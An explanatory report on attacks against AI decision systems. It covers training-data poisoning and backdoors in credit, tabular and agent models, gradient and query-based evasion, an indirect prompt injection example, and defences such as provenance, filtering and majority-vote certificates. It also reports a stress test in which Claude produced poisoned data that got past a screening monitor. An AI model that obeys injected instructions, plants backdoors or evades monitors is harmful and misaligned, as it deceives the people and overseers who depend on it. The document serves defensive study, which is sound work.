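# Protecting AI decision systems from manipulation, and whether the rules cover AI-enabled malware

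## How an AI decision system works and where an attacker can reach it

An AI decision system is software in which a trained model's output decides, or largely decides, what happens to a person, a payment, a file or a message. Banks use these systems to score loan applications and stop suspicious payments, employers to screen job applicants, online platforms to moderate posts, and antivirus products to detect malicious files. In each case someone stands to gain from a wrong answer, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how people cause one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field by what the attacks exploit, which is the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Unlike ordinary software, whose rules programmers write, a model learns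 its rules from data that outsiders often supply.

Criminals can also use AI in their attacks, either by having a model write malware or by building malware that queries a model while it runs. Standards bodies and legislators have written a good deal about protecting AI systems from manipulation, but it is less clear whether any of it protects people from this kind of malware. The two problems are easy to confuse because both are called "AI security".

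### From past loans to a decision

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score every application from 0 to 100 and approves those that score 60 or above. Most of the example follows ordinary practice as described in *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, drew up in discussion with large US banks.

A lending decision starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains a set of inputs: whether the person paid earlier debts on time, how much of their available credit they were using, how long they had held accounts, what kinds of credit they had managed, and how many accounts they had recently opened. It also contains a label, which records whether the person repaid the loan or defaulted.

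Training turns these records into a model, which is a formula f_θ that predicts the label y from one borrower's inputs x. The formula contains many adjustable numbers θ, called parameters. A training algorithm searches for the θ that makes the total error over all past loans, Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), as small as possible, where the loss function L measures how far each prediction is from the label. The developers then freeze θ. When a new application comes in, the software computes f_θ(x) and rescales the result to a score s between 0 and 100. If s is at least 60, the threshold, the lender pays out the loan. Otherwise, it refuses the application.

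Scores of this kind rank applicants against one another, with higher scores meaning lower risk. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of repayment, and FinRegLab notes that the actual likelihood of default changes with the economy. The lender sets the threshold outside the model, so two lenders could use the same model and approve different people.

The last step is more complicated at real lenders. On the 300-to-850 scale common in the United States, a lender might approve automatically at 700, reject below 600 and look more closely at everyone in between. Some lenders rely on the score alone, while others add fixed rules or a human reviewer, and FinRegLab warns that testing the model in isolation misses how far these other steps limit or override it. Likewise, an attacker gains nothing from a higher score if a loan officer then rejects the application. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity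 for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), advice to the EU's cybersecurity agency from its advisory group, calls for policymakers to distinguish AI that supports a decision from AI that makes it. The example lender's AI makes the decision, since nobody looks at an application that scores 60.

Scores can also determine the terms of a loan. In a FinRegLab example, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6%, while one with 660 pays 6.7%, so even someone sure of approval has a reason to raise their score.

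Banks train their underwriting models in batches, so a model stays the same until developers retrain it on newer loans and launch the revised version. Some other systems learn continuously from each new case. Batch training gives the lender a chance to inspect what has changed in the data, and a bad record cannot harm the model until the next retraining.

### Poisoning, evasion and influence

An attacker can reach the lender's decision through the records before training, through the new application, and through any outside material the system consults.

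**Poisoning** means changing the data used to train or fine-tune a model so that it later makes the decisions the attacker wants. Suppose a fraud ring takes out two hundred small loans, names the same obscure employer on every form, and repays each loan on time. At the next retraining, the model learns to treat that employer's name as a sign of reliability. The ring's members then apply for large loans, score in the eighties and disappear with the money. They changed the model's parameters, θ, without breaking into a database or faking a repayment. This kind of poisoning leaves a backdoor in the model, meaning that the effect appears only when an application contains a chosen trigger, here the employer's name.

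**Evasion** means altering an input so that an unchanged model gives the wrong answer. Researchers call an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered for this purpose an adversarial example. Machine-learned credit models can capture nonlinear relationships. In FinRegLab's example, people who use a middling share of their available credit may be safer borrowers than both those who have nearly maxed out their accounts and those who almost never borrow. An applicant who does not intend to repay, and who scores 58 because their cards are idle, could put a few weeks of groceries on one card and raise their score to 61. Many honest people also tidy up their finances before applying for a loan, which is not an attack, but this applicant's purchases count as evasion because they get a bad loan approved.

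**Influence** means steering a decision through material the system is meant to read or score, such as an application letter, a web page or a stored memory, without touching the training data. Suppose the lender adds a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to look up an applicant's business online and pass a summary to the scoring model. The applicant can post false reviews, or hide a line on the company website that instructs any AI reading it to describe the business as thriving. If the language model follows that line as though its user had written it, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI for underwriting because they worry they could not manage the risks, but similar uses of language models are common in other settings. Vassilev and colleagues describe models that draw on company documents, browse the web and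 run commands on a computer.

Evasion and influence both happen after training and leave the model's parameters unchanged. In evasion, the attacker exploits how the model turns inputs into a score, and the alteration carries no message. Grocery purchases on a card, for example, do not assert anything. In influence, the attacker supplies a claim or an instruction that the system accepts without checking. Free text can be used for either. A loan letter with odd misspellings that shift a text classifier's score is evasion, while the same letter with an invented job is influence.

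Terms vary between documents, and even between editions of the same document. In January 2024 NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy that listed "abuse attacks", in which an attacker inserts incorrect information into a web page or document that an AI then absorbs. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, uses the term "resource control" for the ability to control an outside source that a model consumes while in use. It also cites a paper by Wei Zou and colleagues whose title uses "knowledge poisoning" for attacks on retrieval systems, where a model looks things up in a document collection before it answers. Planting a text in such a collection doesn't change the training data, so it is influence by the definitions above. From here on, the three words keep those definitions, whatever label a source uses.

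### What an attacker wants, knows and can touch

Some attackers, such as an applicant who scores 52 and needs eight more points, want one wrong decision. The fraud ring wants many wrong decisions in its own favour. A saboteur may want to make the system unusable, and could do so by corrupting so many training records that the scores become noise, or by sending the model inputs that take enormous amounts of computing time. Vassilev and colleagues class wrong decisions, whether one or many, as integrity violations, and an unusable system as an availability breakdown. A lender whose scores have become noise should find out fairly quickly, but a single bad loan looks like any other default, so defenders will tend to take much longer to notice it.

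The taxonomy's remaining objective is privacy compromise, in which the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model. This does not change any decision directly, but it can help with a later attack, because an attacker who has reconstructed the model can take their time searching it for weaknesses.

Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system holds up in the worst case, including against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker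 knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it.

Gray-box attacks fall between the two, and attacks on the lender probably belong here because the broad categories of data behind credit scores are public. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. This helps honest applicants learn what to repair, but it also shows dishonest ones which input to change. Any further detail the lender reveals matters too, since an attacker can learn far more from "declined, 57" than from "declined".

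Attackers also differ in what they can access. The fraud ring could influence the training data because its own loans became part of it. The applicant with the idle cards could change only an input, and the applicant with the doctored website could change only a source that the system consults. Some attacks need more than one kind of access. A backdoor works only if the attacker can plant the pattern in the training data and present the trigger later. The ring could do both by borrowing and then borrowing again.

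An attacker's control over labels depends on how they are assigned. In lending, borrowers determine their own labels by repaying or not, which a patient fraudster can exploit. Where the defender's staff assign the labels, an attacker may be able to insert records but not control how they are labeled. Insiders and suppliers may also be able to reach the model's parameters or the source code of the training software. Attacks on the underlying computers are conventional break-ins, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

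### Three roles of AI in security

So far AI has been the target of attack, but it can also be a tool for the attacker or the defender. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, gives each role a one-word name. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, such as those used to set insurance premiums or balance loads on power grids. "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing malicious emails. "Defend" covers using AI for protection, for instance to find the few security alerts that matter among many.

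All three can occur at the same lender. Its scoring model needs securing. A criminal may use AI to write malware that reaches a payroll clerk's computer. The lender's security team may have an AI tool that catches the malware, and that tool is itself an AI system that an attacker could poison or evade.

A document about securing AI can leave out criminal uses of AI entirely. It will cover who may edit the loan records, how developers test the model and who can see the scores. A criminal who uses AI to write malware on their own machine touches none of these, and the malware can damage a firm that owns no AI.

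Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, for example, name the same three dimensions but cover only cybersecurity for AI, leaving the other two to possible future papers. Megas and colleagues cover all three. In NIST's announcement of their draft, co-author Barbara Cuthill said that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three." In November 2026, the page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project is now called, still listed the public comments on the draft as under review. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The term is not a description of what a system can do. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents.

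National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes US guidance from October 2026 on incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without instruction from an attacker or anyone else. These incidents fit none of the three roles.

### Malware and how defenders find it

Malware is malicious software, such as viruses and spyware. NIST's glossary has more than a dozen definitions, and a typical one covers software or firmware "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Most define malware by its purpose and effect. One describes software that an adversary designed and operates, but none distinguishes code that a person wrote from code that an AI wrote. AI-enabled malware, meaning malware that AI largely wrote or that queries an AI model while it runs, therefore counts as malware under the glossary.

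Defenders have long relied on signatures, which are fixed fingerprints of known malicious files. A signature might be a sequence of bytes that occurs in one such file and, ideally, nowhere else. Checking for signatures is fast and raises few false alarms, but someone has to find and analyse the malware first. Signatures are also easy to evade. Rutgers University's course notes *Defenses Against Malware* point out that two different machine instructions can both set a value to zero. A malware author can therefore swap one for the other and change the file's bytes without changing what it does.

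Behaviour-based detection monitors what a program does as it runs, often inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that records every action. It flags programs that copy themselves into the startup folder or contact a known command-and-control server (the attacker's computer that sends malware instructions), however their code is disguised. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing malicious until it is outside one. A related method, heuristic detection, looks for suspicious features in a file without requiring an exact match, though Zeltser notes in *How antivirus software works* that people often use "heuristic" and "behavioural" interchangeably.

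Some malware detectors learn from collections of malicious and harmless programs, so they are AI decision systems too. They work like the lender's system, but they score files instead of applications and block files instead of refusing applicants. Their scale is usually reversed, so a high score means danger. Choosing the threshold is just as difficult, because the detector flags legitimate software if the threshold is too low and lets malware through if it is too high.

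## Poisoning: changing what the system learns

Attackers can supply some of the data that credit models and malware detectors learn from. In 2012, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that poisoned records could degrade a support vector machine, then a popular type of classifier. In 2017, Tianyu Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in image-recognition networks using a method called BadNets. Researchers have since studied attacks on language models and on the tables of records that banks and hospitals use.

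### How poisoned data gets in

Language models first learn from web text, a stage called pretraining, and anyone can add text to the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted under a web page would end up in training data, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. Of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl, 3.4% had comment sections. The software that turns pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters for junk, language and quality. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training data. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated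 commenting. Planted advertisements don't work, because their text never reaches the plain-text copy.

An attacker can also tamper with a dataset that many developers share. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. Graf and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that an attacker can buy addresses on such a list to control what later developers download. The same work showed that an attacker could poison Wikipedia, which most large training sets include.

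Many systems keep learning from their users. Developers may retrain a fraud model on payments that customers dispute, and a moderation model on posts that users report, so people who collude can supply false labels. Developers also train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, which companies often buy from contractors or assemble from several sources. One dishonest supplier or careless purchase can be enough to poison the dataset. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues treat imperfect curation as a separate threat from malicious fine-tuning. They found that OpenAI's GPT models were vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data despite moderation systems.

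A company that downloads a model trained by someone else may also get a backdoor, and fine-tuning the model on clean data does not always remove it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Their most effective trigger was ordinary text of a kind that could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. A rare string planted in material that the agent read worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary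 tests.

Poisoning sometimes persists less in larger models. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, clean fine-tuning removed more of it as model size increased. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. How well poisoning persists therefore seems to depend on the behaviour being planted.

### Lower accuracy, one wrong decision, or a backdoor

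A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything has to poison a fairly large share of its data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the text, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text), and C and a are fitted constants.

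Standard theory predicts that a equals 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Training on clean data leaves the parameters where the error is at a minimum. A small share of poison, ε, moves them a distance proportional to ε, and the error near a minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that shifted with the size of the model and the length of training. They attribute this to rare examples, which carry a lot of information but are hard to tell from poison.

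An attacker who wants just one wrong decision needs far less poisoned data, sometimes only a single record. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) attacked 1,480 cases from 30 public datasets with two possible labels. For each case, Alparslan replaced one of up to 2,400 training records with an exact copy of the case, gave the copy the wrong label, and retrained the model. This flipped 98.7% of the decisions that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had originally got right. The equivalent figure was 52% for CatBoost, another tree-based method, but only 1.8% for logistic regression. Copies with the correct label flipped none.

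The difference probably arises because decision trees can create a small region around one record, while logistic regression fits a single weighted sum to all records at once. Without an attack, logistic regression was also the least accurate model, so a lender would give up some accuracy for its stability. Alparslan chose the datasets to suit another type of model, so the percentages may not hold for tabular data in general.

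The other type, the tabular foundation model, reads labelled records when it makes a prediction instead of training on them. One false record flipped the prediction in 53% of cases for one such model and 65% for another, while performance on the remaining cases hardly changed. The attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining and can delete the record afterwards. Poisoned documents in a retrieval system or an assistant's memory also take effect without retraining, but they count as influence.

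A backdoor affects every input that carries the trigger. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in models that make the kinds of prediction banks use, such as whether a person has a high income or will accept an offer. Their attack changes several entries in a record at once, including categories such as occupation, and keeps the new values close to common ones. They designed the trigger on one model, then used the poisoned data to train XGBoost, a tree-based method widely used in industry. With 1% of records poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 98.5% to 99.1% of the time on census data and 93.6% to 95.2% on bank marketing data. Accuracy on clean records stayed within a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

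Tajalli and colleagues also reported success rates above 99% for XGBoost on card-fraud data. However, 99.8% of those payments belong to one class, so the census and marketing results are better evidence. Their attacker could see and edit the whole training set, which a data supplier or an insider might be able to do, but a borrower would not.

*Secure yet fragile* studies medical image classifiers that several sites train together without pooling their data. A single compromised site can poison the shared model with a backdoor. When the sites' updates were combined in the standard way, the backdoor worked on up to 99.93% of triggered images in one dataset and 100% in another. A different method reduced this to 0% on a third dataset but was still highly vulnerable on the second, so a hospital could not rely on it.

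Testing accuracy on clean data will reveal crude poisoning but not a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipped labels visibly reduced the accuracy of simple image classifiers. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, even with 20% of the images poisoned.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

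Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

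Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, then contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

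The table shows how much of the text 250 documents make up at each size. The last column shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
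| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, collecting more data doesn't make developers safer, and it gives attackers more places to plant something. Filtering also has to be much better. A filter that catches 90% of the poison still leaves 250 documents if the attacker plants 2,500, a minute fraction of the text. A filter that catches 99% raises the number the attacker must plant to 25,000, still well below the 155,000 in the last row.

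Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, or whether complicated behaviours need more documents. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as clean training continued. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor can survive the later stages of training, but their results suggest that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. When they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare-string version of their attack worked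 on only 1.4% of prompts, a figure from a single training run.

Other results suggest that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on training from human preferences in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a universal backdoor, one that works whatever the request. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an attack that made a model fonder of Catholicism whenever a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with twice as many of each. The researchers conclude that the percentage matters and the count does not, though the attack may already have reached full strength at 2,000 poisoned samples. The fixed-count result is best established for simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish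 or switching language, but it is still the safer assumption for a defender.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to poisoned training data can make the poison more effective. They told a language model to answer only in German, then collected 5,000 of its replies to requests from a user called Michael to continue sequences of numbers. The replies contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these replies alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number sequences written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model responded in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names.

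They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing numbers) always appears together with the trigger (the name), so the training process cannot tell which of them goes with German. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect disappears in conversations that have nothing to do with numbers. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves only the name to account for it. The share of the behaviour that carries over is

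L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how strongly training holds back from linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 0.03 on their own and L ≈ 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

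The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which is closer to a typical decision system. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The classifier then read 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

The language-model experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and enough poisoned data sometimes produced a backdoor without any clean data. Even so, they suggest that a company that fine-tunes a trial model on a supplier's dataset alone and sees nothing wrong may still get a backdoor when it mixes that dataset with its own.

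### Provenance and filtering

A provenance record shows where each batch of data came from, who handled it and when. Digital signatures make these records harder to fake. The supplier's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Recipients can then check that the file is the one the supplier signed. Official advice on data security recommends both measures.

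Signed hashes would defeat an attacker who takes over a web address in a public dataset, because the new content would not match. But they can't show that the original data was trustworthy. The fraud ring's repaid loans were real, so the lender's records of them would be complete and correctly signed, but still poisoned. Most web text has no accountable supplier to sign it. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Alparslan also recommends keeping a trace of the data behind each prediction, since an attacker may delete the false record afterwards.

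Outlier filtering removes records that look unusual, such as those that lie far from all others or whose labels disagree with those of similar records. A check for duplicates would catch Alparslan's attack, which uses exact copies, but not Tajalli and colleagues' attack, which keeps poisoned records close to the most common values in the table and got past popular outlier detectors. Poisoned web documents written as ordinary prose are similarly hard for a filter to detect.

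Strict filters also discard honest records. Halder and colleagues analyze this tradeoff for a filter that caps the influence of any one record at τ. A low cap discards information from rare but genuine cases, adding an error of about τ^(−β), while a high cap lets in poison, adding about ε·τ^γ, where β and γ depend on the data. The two errors balance when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the total damage is then proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)). If β and γ are both 1, the damage is proportional to ε instead of its square, so 1% poison does a tenth as much harm as 10%, not a hundredth. For the lender, the rare cases might be self-employed applicants or recent immigrants, who would get less accurate scores.

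AI companies also use language models to screen training text for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test of this screening at Anthropic. The researchers asked the company's model Claude to write data that would make a small research model misbehave, while getting past a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers designed the test to favour the attacker, and Anthropic has other defences besides screening. The result still shows that harmful training data can pass a screen, at least when the attacker can test against it. Companies can make this kind of attack harder by keeping their monitors private and limiting how often outsiders can test against them.

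### Scanning and retraining

Backdoor scanners examine a model after training. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign any input to a given class, and flags the model if one class needs a suspiciously small change. Other scanners look for inputs that produce unusual internal values in the model. Tajalli and colleagues tested four defences against their attack on tabular data. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix missed it every time. Spectral Signatures missed it in over 78% of cases, even under the settings least favourable to the attacker. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of a network that clean data rarely activates and then trains it further, failed in more than 75% of cases. Most research on backdoors concerns images, which may partly explain the poor results.

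Scanning also requires some idea of what to look for, and a defender doesn't know the trigger or what it is meant to set off. For agents, Hu and colleagues think checking each action before it runs is more practical, because a dangerous command looks the same whatever triggered it.

Once a defender knows which records are poisoned, they can retrain without them. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) presents a faster way to do this for boosted decision trees, the family that includes XGBoost. The method updates an existing model as though the deleted records had never been in it. In the paper's test, a planted backdoor worked every time before the poisoned records were deleted. Afterwards, the trigger had no more effect than on a clean model. Identifying the poisoned records is the hard part, and good provenance makes it much easier. If one supplier turns out to be dishonest, the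 lender can remove everything that supplier ever sent. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived further training on clean data, which shows that such training is a much weaker remedy than removing the records.

### A guarantee by majority vote

All the defences described so far can fail against an attacker who knows about them. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack below a stated size can change the decision. One way to get such a proof for poisoning is to split the training data into slices, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote.

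Suppose the lender uses 250 slices. A hash of each loan record determines which slice it goes into, so every record is in exactly one. Each of the 250 models learns only from its own slice. The models vote 165 to 85 to reject a new application.

An attacker who inserts or deletes one record changes one slice, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "reject" to "approve", which narrows the 80-vote margin by two. After k insertions or deletions, at least 165 − k models vote "reject" and at most 85 + k vote "approve". With k = 39, the vote is at worst 126 to 124, and the lender still rejects the application. With k = 40, it could be tied at 125. The certificate therefore covers any 39 inserted or deleted records, or 40 if ties go to "reject", regardless of what the records contain or how clever the attacker is.

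Editing a record counts as one deletion plus one insertion, because the new version may be assigned to a different slice. So the same vote withstands 19 edits, or 20 if ties go to "reject". Alparslan's attack swaps one record for another, so a margin of six votes would defeat it.

The proof depends on two conditions. Each record's slice must depend only on the record itself, because assigning slices by position in a file would let one insertion shift every record after it. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that an untouched slice always produces the same model. If both conditions hold, the guarantee applies even when the poison is already in the data. If at most 39 records are bad, the lender would have made the same decision without them. That decision could still be wrong, and the certificate does not cover changes to the application itself.

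It also wouldn't have stopped the fraud ring, which added 200 loans. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models withstands only 124 insertions, or 125 with a favourable tie rule. To certify a decision against 200 insertions, the lender would need at least 400 models, all in agreement.

More slices mean less data for each model. If the lender has 500,000 past loans, each of the 250 models trains on about 2,000. If 3% of borrowers default, that includes about 60 defaults. The vote recovers some of the lost accuracy because the models make different mistakes, but it will usually do worse than one model trained on all the data. Accuracy falls most on rare patterns. If a new type of fraud has 100 known examples, at most 100 of the 250 models would train on any of them. Weaker models also disagree more, which narrows the margins and shrinks the certificates.

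If the computation needed for training scales with the amount of data, training all 250 models takes about as much as training one on the full dataset, since the slices add up to the original. Running the system takes more work, because every application needs 250 predictions and the lender has to store, test and document 250 models. That is manageable with small decision trees but impractical for large language models, where splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would leave each of 250 copies with about one billion.

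## Evasion: inputs built to get the wrong decision

Unlike poisoning, evasion works immediately on a finished model. Suppose the lender asks applicants to upload a scanned pay slip and uses a second model to check the scan for forgery. An applicant who has edited the salary wants the scan to show the false figure to human readers and still pass the forgery check.

Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004. Vassilev and colleagues report that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

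### Why small changes add up

The simplest possible checker gives the scan a linear score,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white, wᵢ is the weight the checker learned for that pixel, and b is a constant. The checker flags the slip as forged if z is above 0. The applicant wants to lower z without changing any pixel by more than e. The best way is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight by e, and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by e. Each pixel then lowers the score by e·|wᵢ|, and all of them together lower it by e·Σ|wᵢ|.

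If a scan has 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, an attacker can change every pixel by 0.05, a twentieth of the distance from black to white, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0. A forged slip that scored 0.7 would then score −0.3, and the checker would accept it.

Random specks of the same size would hardly change the score, because about half would push it up and half would push it down, leaving a combined effect of typically around 0.03. A checker can therefore work well on scans from dirty scanners and still fail against someone who knows whether each of its weights is positive or negative.

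A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its gradient does the same job for any particular scan. The gradient ∇z lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. For a small change δ, z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + ∇z(x)·δ, which is a linear score again, with the gradient in place of the weights. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

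x′ = x + e·sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y)).

The method moves every pixel by e in whichever direction raises the loss L, the error that training tries to reduce. Training software already computes the gradients needed to find these directions, so the attack takes little computation. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull any pixel that has moved by more than e back to that limit.

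Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this, reporting that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack works because many small changes add up, but that probably doesn't explain why networks are so vulnerable to changes in some directions. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that networks rely on features that do not match what people see.

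### Attacks from outside

The applicant with the edited pay slip can't compute a gradient, because the lender keeps the model on its own servers. But they can estimate one if the checker returns a score. They submit the scan, brighten one pixel, submit it again and note how far the score moved. Repeating this for every pixel would take 1,001 queries for the small scan above and millions for a real one, so practical attacks change many pixels at once or search at random. If the checker only answers "accept" or "reject", the attacker can start from a scan that passes and change it in small steps towards the forged one, keeping only the changes that still pass. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

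Companies that sell access to models limit how fast customers can query them. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists limits for commercial face recognition, including 20 requests a minute on the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face and 10 a second by default on its paid tiers. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would take 50 minutes on the free tier. The lender can restrict queries more tightly, because each one is a loan application in somebody's name and it can refuse the tenth upload from the same person.

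Giving out less precise scores is a weaker protection. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attacked seven models that choose from a fixed list of answers, using only the probabilities the models returned. Three of the models rounded these to two decimal places. When rounding hid changes in the target answer's probability, the search looked for a fall in the leading answer's probability instead. A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model. The added text asserts a false answer, so this is influence rather than evasion, but the same kind of search works for evasion.

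Transfer attacks need no queries to the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses its gradients to build an input, and relies on that input fooling the target too. This often works because different models learn similar boundaries between classes. Many forgery detectors are especially exposed because they build on CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. In *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered fake images until CLIP's internal representation of them moved towards phrases such as "seamless blending" and away from phrases such as "unnatural boundaries". They then tested the images on six detectors they had not queried during the attack.

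The SIDA detector's recognition rate for tampered images fell from 93.7% to 12.0% after pixels were changed by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range. This limit is less than a third of the change per pixel in the pay slip example. All six detectors lost between 44% and 94% of their original accuracy at spotting fakes. Since all six use CLIP or a variant of it, the result may not apply to a checker that the lender trains from scratch. But a company that saves money by building on a popular public model gives outsiders something close to white-box access.

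### Patches and signs

Some systems take input from a camera, so the attacker has to alter an object instead of a file. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. These attacks usually make large changes to a small area rather than slight changes to every pixel. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers optimise it over many simulated views.

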